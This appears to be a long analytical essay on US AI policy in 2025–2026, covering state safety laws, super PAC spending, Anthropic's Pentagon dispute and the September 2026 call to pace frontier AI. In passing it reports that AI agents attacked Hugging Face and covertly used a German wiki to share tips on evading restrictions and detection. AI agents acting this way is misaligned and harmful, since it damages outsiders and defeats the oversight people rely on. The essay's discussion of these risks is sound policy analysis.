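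### What the critics stand to gain

Nvidia profits when companies build AI quickly, and a pause or a strict testing regime could reduce demand for its chips. It also profits from selling to China. But it supplies Anthropic and OpenAI, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Huang is therefore attacking the opinions of a customer whose success makes him money, which suggests that he objects to the policies Anthropic supports more than to the company.

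Critics of safety rules often say that regulation would let China win the AI race. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Scott Alexander's reply. He estimates that America has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training, reducing the advantage to about 9.8 times. He estimates that the advantage could be 30 times or 1.7 times, depending on chip policy.

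If these figures are even roughly right, someone whose main fear is China should care far more about chip exports than about safety tests. Defenders of exports reply that a ban encourages China to build its own chip industry. That is a serious argument, but Nvidia would need to make it whether or not it was true.

Investors have similar interests. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group hostile to Sacks, describes his extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency. Andreessen's firm funds start-ups that might have to comply with new rules or that build on other companies' open models. Meta fought SB 1047 when giving away its models was central to its strategy. Yann LeCun, who calls the danger science fiction, runs his own AI company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that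 Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group supporting candidates who favour safety rules, while an opposing group with billionaire backers planned to spend $125 million.

The administration wants rapid adoption and American dominance in AI, and a regulator that delayed new models would hinder both. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes an unlikely but durable alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley. Sacks belongs to both, and the council he chairs includes several people whose companies would gain from his advice. He accuses Anthropic of wanting regulation for its own benefit, but a company can benefit just as much from a lack of regulation.

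Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting attacks on people who warn about AI. Johnston, who campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, concedes that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too.

### Why a motive doesn't refute a claim

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and an independent expert then issues a warning. If the expert had a 90% chance of issuing it if the danger were real and a 30% chance if it weren't, the warning triples the odds of catastrophe from 1:19 to 3:19. The estimate rises to about 14%.

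Now suppose the warning comes from a company that profits from fear and would issue it with 90% probability whether or not the danger is real. The estimate stays at 5%. The company's motive can make its warning worthless as evidence, but the warning is evidence of safety only if the company is more likely to issue it when there is no danger. Likewise, if Huang would call extinction "nonsense" whatever the truth, his saying so is no reason to feel reassured.

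The hosts of "All-In" seem to accept this distinction. *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, a hostile review of one of their attacks on Anthropic, credits them with repeatedly agreeing that existential risk from AI is real.

People who suspect capture also disagree about what to do. Sacks doesn't want a regulator at all. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI more concentrated and less transparent. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) argues that Trump is foolish to reject regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. Noah's position fits the evidence from the leaked bill best. A legislator who distrusts Anthropic can require evaluators that the labs neither choose nor pay, without first settling how sincere Amodei is.

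## 2025 and 2026: state laws, election money and the Pentagon

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. They included the ban in President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the House of Representatives passed in May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the ban and would otherwise have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

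Supporters of the moratorium argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. The opponents had little in common, and hardly any of their objections depended on a view about extinction. They included 40 state attorneys general, child-safety campaigners and Dario Amodei, who wrote in the *New York Times* that ten years was far too long for a technology changing this fast. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against cloning musicians' voices.

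In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause to fit the budget rules, so that it applied only to states that took money from a new $500 million fund. Blackburn agreed with him on a five-year version with exemptions, then abandoned it a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than voted to remove it, because Cruz's side had clearly lost by then and he voted for removal himself.

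### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York then enacted the first American laws aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after she and the sponsors agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

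| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million a year | Much the same group |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same documents |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
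| Who receives the reports | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the financial regulator |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 addresses single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. It also protects whistleblowers, forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The last requirement matters because an AI that speeds up its developer's research could be dangerous before anyone sells it.

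The sponsors gave up a lot to get this far. Scott Wiener had already abandoned parts of SB 1047, and he also dropped a requirement in an earlier draft of SB 53 for outside audits from 2030. Bores and Gounardes lost a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, along with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The remaining requirements are mostly that a company write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. A company with a weak plan can comply easily. The penalties are also tiny for the companies that matter most. Anthropic had annualised revenue of $65 billion in August 2026, so a $1 million penalty would equal about eight minutes of its revenue. The laws probably influence companies mainly through embarrassment, and by giving prosecutors and employees a written promise to compare with what a company does.

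### The attempt to override the states

Republican leaders tried to attach a new ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill in late 2025, and failed again. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order. In it, he directed the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states concerned. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would override state rules on AI development.

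An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one depended on judges, on Congress, and on how much states wanted the money. It did not deter every legislature. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped pass SB 315, another transparency law, in Illinois in early 2026. By December 2026 Congress still had not passed a law overriding state laws, and the three main frontier AI bills before it would leave stronger state laws in place.

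The case for preemption has some merit, because a developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state ends up regulating everyone. But "fifty different rules" describes the many state bills on hiring, deepfakes and chatbots much better than it describes the laws on catastrophic risk, where New York copied much of California's law. The moratorium would also have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

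### The super PACs

Leading the Future, the largest super PAC devoted to AI, launched in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The group's main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It wanted a single national standard for AI with light regulation. It copied the method of the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC had spent about $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost.

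Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network called Public First to support candidates who favour safety rules. This was the group that received Anthropic's $20 million in February 2026. (Amodei thanks Carson for comments on his June essay, so the two are hardly strangers.)

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the two networks' spending for The Intercept using federal election records. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays the main figures:

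- The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and $21.3 million of it, or 42%, went on supporting or opposing Bores.
- By 26 October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although it had reported $34 million in cash.
- Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.
- Leading the Future had routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this breaks disclosure rules.

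Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June. In November the Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voters' anger about data centres helped the Democrats, while groups that wanted faster AI development struggled to turn money into victories. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the AI super PACs lost their biggest bet of the general election and that most of the Republicans they backed lost too. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

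#### Did the money work?

It is tempting to conclude that the money beat Bores in June and backfired in November. Neither conclusion is safe.

Win rates are nearly useless for measuring a super PAC's influence on elections. A group that backs 18 candidates in safe seats and two in close races can advertise a 90% success rate even if both of the close races are lost and its money changed no results. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found roughly this pattern in the $250 million that crypto and AI super PACs spent together. Their candidates won the safe races, but most of their money in competitive races backed losers.

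The losses don't show that the money was wasted, either. It was a bad year for Republicans, and nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without help. In Manhattan, the $21.3 million includes spending on both sides, and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had endorsed Lasher. Some of the advertising wasn't about the RAISE Act and instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with immigration-enforcement contracts. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...". Money is more likely to have decided a North Carolina primary in March, where Public First's network spent over $1 million on Representative Valerie Foushee and she won by about a percentage point, though many other things could account for a margin that small.

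A legislator who watched Bores's race may decide not to sponsor an AI bill. This effect would matter most for policy, but it is also the hardest to see because such decisions leave no record. The frontier AI bills now before Congress suggest that the race did not deter everyone.

### What the public thinks

Americans mostly tell pollsters that they want more regulation. Pew Research Center asked people whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or that it would not go far enough. In results published in April 2025, 58% chose "not far enough" and 21% chose "too far". That spring, Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that means fewer rules. In that poll, 80% chose keeping the rules and 9% chose faster development.

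The wording of the Gallup question favors regulation. The answer supporting regulation combines AI safety with data security, which almost everybody likes, and doesn't mention China. A question about losing a race to China would probably have produced a smaller majority for regulation, though its wording would be biased against it.

About 43% of Americans polled by YouGov in mid-2025 were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race. A person can be "somewhat concerned" about something they think very unlikely, so this figure doesn't show how likely respondents thought extinction was. All three polls predate the incidents of July 2026.

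They give little evidence about what moves votes. Chow found that the AI issue in the midterms was data centres, which people can see from the road and suspect of raising their electricity bills. Amodei thinks the hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. He may be right, but the theory suits him because he needs many data centres. Safety campaigners should be equally careful about counting these voters as supporters.

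### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's most serious fight with the government was over a contract. The main facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

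In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a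 danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

Amodei refused. On the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case for it, told Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

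#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures. The company cannot see the military's prompts, or change or switch off a model once the military has it, although Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

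The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). This fear makes more sense for a future version of Claude than for one already in use, because Anthropic would train the future version before handing it over. But the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

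The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures, including the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

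Congress could also settle part of the dispute. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a clause in a defence bill, as it stood in July, that would bar the government from designating an American company for declining contract terms.

#### From whether it is safe to who decides

Anthropic began by arguing that Claude might kill the wrong people. Nobody in the government seems to have tried hard to rebut this. Hegseth answered that a supplier should not have "veto power" over the military, and after that the two sides argued mostly about authority rather than risk.

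Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's case more calmly than Hegseth did. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical technology. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, commanders had good reason to object, and most voters would probably rather have elected officials make such decisions.

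But the Pentagon could have bought another model, as Hegseth himself pointed out. It did not need to punish a company for refusing its terms. "Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds when the law is older than the technology. For example, agencies can already buy Americans' personal data from private companies, and AI could analyse all of it at once.

At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas stressed how unpredictable it was, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Safety researchers have long made the same arguments for keeping AI away from weapons, but here these arguments helped a department that wanted fewer restrictions. In his written opinion, Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", nearly the reverse of the fear that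 people won't be able to shut AI models down.

The episode also bears on the charge that Anthropic's warnings are a business strategy. The contract was small, at most $100 million a year, but the company says the designation cost it billions in lost business shortly before its public offering. Hegseth had told the company three days earlier what he would do. A company interested only in money would probably have signed. Its refusal is decent evidence that Amodei meant what he said about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but much weaker evidence about whether he is right about extinction.

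### Amodei's proposals of June 2026

Amodei published "Policy on the AI Exponential" in June, while both cases were still open. He argued that transparency laws had been the right choice when nobody knew what form the dangers would take, but that Claude Mythos's effect on cybersecurity had shown the risks were real. He now wanted the government to treat frontier models more like aircraft:

- Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
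- The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism.
- Developers would have to guard their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

Amodei goes well beyond safety in the rest of the essay. He proposes wage insurance and tax incentives to discourage layoffs, and perhaps a basic income if AI permanently reduces demand for workers. He also wants faster drug approval and a coalition of democracies that shares advanced chips and denies them to adversaries.

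Two of his proposals address the dispute with the Pentagon. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk. Such limits work better as law than as a supplier's terms of service, which bind only that supplier's customers. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic.

The Pentagon dispute supplies a better objection to the testing plan than Sacks's "DMV for AI", which was the best known. In February the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from federal work and from every military contractor, and a judge later found that it did so to punish criticism. Amodei's plan would give the same government the power to stop Anthropic's products. He limits that power to four dangers to prevent this kind of abuse, but one of them, "loss of control", is vague enough for a hostile official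 to apply too broadly.

The comparison with aircraft also overstates how good the tests are. Aviation regulators have a century of crashes to learn from and know a good deal about why wings fail. Nobody has a test for loss of control that would prove a model safe if it passed, and METR found in October that Anthropic's own evidence was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment. Tests of hacking skill are much more developed, so the plan would probably work best against misuse.

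People more worried than Amodei can object to his timing. He accepts that AI may "perhaps relatively soon" resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes and need harsher rules, but he doesn't want legislators to impose them prematurely. Yet he also writes that Congress can take several years to act and that powerful AI may be only a year or two away. On that timeline, a law that Congress begins once the danger is obvious will arrive too late. He replies that early rules tend to target the wrong things, and that under a fixed list of requirements a company could easily devote 95% of its compliance effort to things that turn out to matter very little. Congress could let a regulator tighten the rules later, but Anthropic's treatment in February makes that kind of discretion hard to trust.

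Finally, the power to block a model applies to its deployment. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

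## September 2026: a resignation, a call to slow down and a split industry

In June 2026 Dario Amodei wanted governments to be able to block the release of a dangerous model. By September he wanted companies to slow the development of more capable models. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis broadly agreed with him, while Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, David Sacks and President Trump objected.

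People inside the companies had been discussing a slowdown since at least July, when more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed an open letter about it. According to the blog Noahpinion, they asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support, and Altman told an interviewer the same day that the industry might have to pace itself. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, which is easier for a company to support than an immediate slowdown.

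OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) on 6 September. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had a shared set of safety standards.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in a series of posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

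Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure around it, though he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

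The posts got more than 100 million views overnight and had 169 million by 13 September. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts the later count at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI over safety. X counts views rather than people, so the audience was smaller than these numbers suggest. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the whole previous year. Not all of that increase was due to Coxon, because newspapers were also reporting new details of the summer's incidents.

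Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% over "the next decade", to 2036. Coxon was writing about the period to the end of 2030, and a 10% chance spread evenly over ten years would mean about 4% by then. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence.

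Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Senior people may well know more, but the pattern would probably exist even if experience taught people nothing about the risk, since Anthropic's founders started the company partly because they were already worried. Paul Christiano is a more useful witness because he no longer works for a frontier developer. After leaving, he led safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk because of recent progress.

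A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". If the official meant that worried people reinforce one another's fears, the suspicion is reasonable for a small field whose members mostly know each other. Such reinforcement would explain why so many of them agree, but it wouldn't show that they are wrong.

Coxon's authority is limited, because he had been at Anthropic for only about four months and knew OpenAI much better. But he told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

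Then Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". The two men disagreed mainly about what someone who believes in the danger should do. Amodei continues because he thinks stopping alone would leave the most powerful AI to less careful developers. The reasoning is coherent, but any company can use it to justify developing AI at almost any speed.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

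Amodei published his answer, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on Saturday 12 September. He wrote that two developments had convinced him that investing in safety was no longer enough.

He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He thought this could happen too fast for people to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". METR's November investigation of Anthropic partly supported him, though METR dated the acceleration to October 2025 and could only guess how much of it was due to AI.

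The other was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei accepted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared what an equally misaligned and more capable group of agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would still be less than Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold, but Amodei expected the potential damage to keep growing.

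Amodei's extrapolation assumes that misalignment stays the same while capability rises. Later tests by the UK AI Security Institute give mixed evidence on this, since Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 but OpenAI's newer models behaved worse than its earlier ones. OpenAI could also have prevented much of the damage in July by acting on its own alarms. So developers could avoid the outcome Amodei fears without a slowdown if they all did a good job, but he doesn't trust that they will.

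#### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

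This answers the objection that a pause is useless if nobody makes progress during it. But he also wants more time for society to decide how to use AI, and legislators could have used that time in 2023 too. A developer that waits until its models are dangerous enough to study will also have less time to study them.

Gaining a year or two would take a large slowdown. If critical models are one year away at the current pace, every developer would have to halve its pace to gain an extra year, or cut it to a third to gain two. Halving the pace may be less drastic than it sounds. If METR's central estimate is right and Anthropic's progress has been running at 1.9 times its earlier speed, halving it would roughly restore the speed of mid-2025. Amodei himself says progress would "still seem fast".

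#### The three steps

| Step | What Amodei proposes | Who had committed by 16 September |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each frontier developer, check that it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Democratic coordination | Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Nobody |
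| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them | Nobody |

Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to make them do the same. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. They would assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. This partly fills the gap in Amodei's June proposals, which would have let governments block only the release of a model.

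Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but giving them access doesn't itself slow progress. Every step that would limit progress needs other people's agreement. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

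### OpenAI's position

OpenAI published its own position a few days before Amodei's essay. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, saying the company would advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Lehane wanted mandatory national safety requirements, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. He also wanted shared measures of how close companies were to recursive self-improvement.

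On paper this is at least as ambitious as Amodei's plan. Lehane mentions stopping, while Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. OpenAI also said it would work with other frontier developers with or without government support. Shared measures of self-improvement would be particularly useful, because companies would struggle to agree on limits to something they each measure differently.

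Altman defined pacing more cautiously. He wrote that AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have significant costs. By that definition, any company that spends time on safety is already pacing. He also wrote that American competitive pressure should never justify recklessness.

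Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that OpenAI delayed the launch of Astra to strengthen the model's safeguards, and that Altman told employees the company was considering slowing development. The delayed launch is only modest evidence of a slowdown, because a company can keep training its next model in the meantime.

Lehane also said that OpenAI would continue to support state laws that strengthen AI safety. Readers had some reason to doubt this. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and its president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund the campaign against Alex Bores. (Brockman gave the money personally, so OpenAI can say that it was not company policy.)

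Musk posted "Dario is right" and added that human-level AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had been saying similar things since 2014.

### The objections

#### The danger is not real

Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Huang opposed the slowdown, and Yann LeCun also rejected its premise.

A sceptic can make a better case than Trump did by pointing out that the summer's worst incidents happened during hacking tests with safeguards switched off, and that their immediate consequences were limited. Amodei is predicting what a stronger group of agents could do, and he offers no measurement to support the figure of 6 to 12 months. If powerful AI arrives more slowly than he expects, companies will have time to fix these problems without slowing down.

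That is an argument for waiting, and it depends on knowing when to stop. Calling the warnings a "hoax" is a different accusation, because it implies that the people giving them know they are false. That is hard to believe, since Coxon gave up shares and Amodei was debating extinction with Yudkowsky in 2013. Trump himself signed voluntary commitments with AI companies on 29 September.

#### Each company can look after its own models

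Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, and ABC News describes some technology leaders as bristling at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. There is a fair argument for this position. A company knows its own systems best, and one that has solved a problem shouldn't have to wait for a rival that hasn't. An agreement between the biggest developers to hold back their products could also protect them from competition, however good their intentions.

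But an AI company's mistake may harm outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Nolan also reports that OpenAI kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits, using it as a message board to exchange tips on evading restrictions and detection. If a developer can keep such an event to itself, outsiders have little reason to trust its assurances about its own safety.

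This supports mandatory reporting and outside evaluators more directly than it supports slowing down. Zuckerberg could accept both measures and still object to limits on progress. He would then have to explain how a careful company can maintain its standards while a careless one is catching up, the problem coordination is supposed to solve.

#### China would not slow down

Sacks had argued in August that China would keep developing AI while American companies waited for a regulator's approval. Amodei anticipated this objection, saying that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI".

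American companies can gain only a limited amount of time by slowing down if Chinese companies keep going. Suppose the Americans are six months ahead and slow to half speed. The Chinese catch up after 12 months, during which the Americans make six months of progress, so the slowdown has delayed the most advanced models by six months. If the Americans slow to quarter speed instead, the Chinese catch up after eight months, during which the Americans make two months of progress, and the delay is again six months.

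In this simple model the delay always equals the lead, so Amodei's "extra year or two" requires either a lead that long or Chinese cooperation. The model is too pessimistic if Chinese developers rely on copying American ones, as the White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of doing, because slower American progress would then slow them too. Even so, Sacks's objection is serious for any plan that includes only democracies.

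Amodei's answer is global coordination, but Chinese officials also objected. In his essay, he proposes a slowdown meant to keep America ahead and restrictions on China's supply of chips, so they have little to gain from agreeing. He can't easily drop the promise to keep America ahead, because he would lose much of his audience in Washington.

He proposes getting around the problem by starting with agreements that suit everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban is worth having, and negotiating it would give both sides some practice in checking compliance, but it would not slow AI development. A Chinese government would agree to slow down only if it thought that losing control of AI endangered China, whoever was ahead. That isn't hopeless, since China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which mentions loss of control.

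#### Slowing down is not enough

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports his argument that even AI's developers concede it could endanger humanity's future. Manufacturers of most other products would not be allowed to continue at a slightly lower speed if they said their product had a 10% chance of killing everyone.

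Amodei thinks not building AI would either deprive people of enormous benefits or put the technology in the hands of authoritarian powers. The benefits matter less if one takes Hubinger's estimate seriously, since a cure that arrives two years late is much better than extinction. The point about authoritarian powers is harder to answer. By the arithmetic above, a complete American pause would delay the most advanced models no more than a partial slowdown would, because Chinese companies would catch up sooner. Sanders's pause would need China's agreement at least as much as Amodei's plan does.

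A ban on superintelligence also needs a test that regulators can apply before superintelligence exists. They would have to measure something else instead, such as computing power or the share of AI research that AI does by itself. OpenAI's proposed measures of self-improvement could help, so Sanders and the companies may need some of the same tools for different purposes.

#### The companies should not set the pace

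Dave Karpf, a long-standing critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes and agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and would change if they hindered the company.

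Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator working in the same office with the same skills and a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for one. Paying evaluators as much as Anthropic's staff might only shift the conflict of interest to their funders, because Karpf expects the money to come from people who are heavily invested in the company.

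He compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. The comparison supports his point about money better than his point about government, because American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor. Andersen still failed as an auditor, partly because Enron was a valuable client. A law that requires evaluators but lets AI companies choose and pay them could fail in the same way.

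Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute also questioned the evaluators' independence. Karpf quotes a blunter critic, SE Gyges, who wrote that METR "is not meaningfully independent" and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

METR's conduct since then partly answers the charge of dependence. Its October review of Anthropic's risk report was much harsher than one would expect from a captured inspector, and drew on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Amodei had admitted in his essay that, in such reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, treats this as the essay's most important admission. The admission is a good argument for having someone independent inside the company make that choice.

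Gyges's point about authority still holds, since METR can criticise Anthropic but cannot make it do anything. Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, because the essay asks governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. But Karpf had said the details mattered most, and he was largely right about them, because the draft bill that Politico published five weeks later let evaluators certify themselves and let the companies pay them.

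### Who was behind the warnings, and who was behind the attacks?

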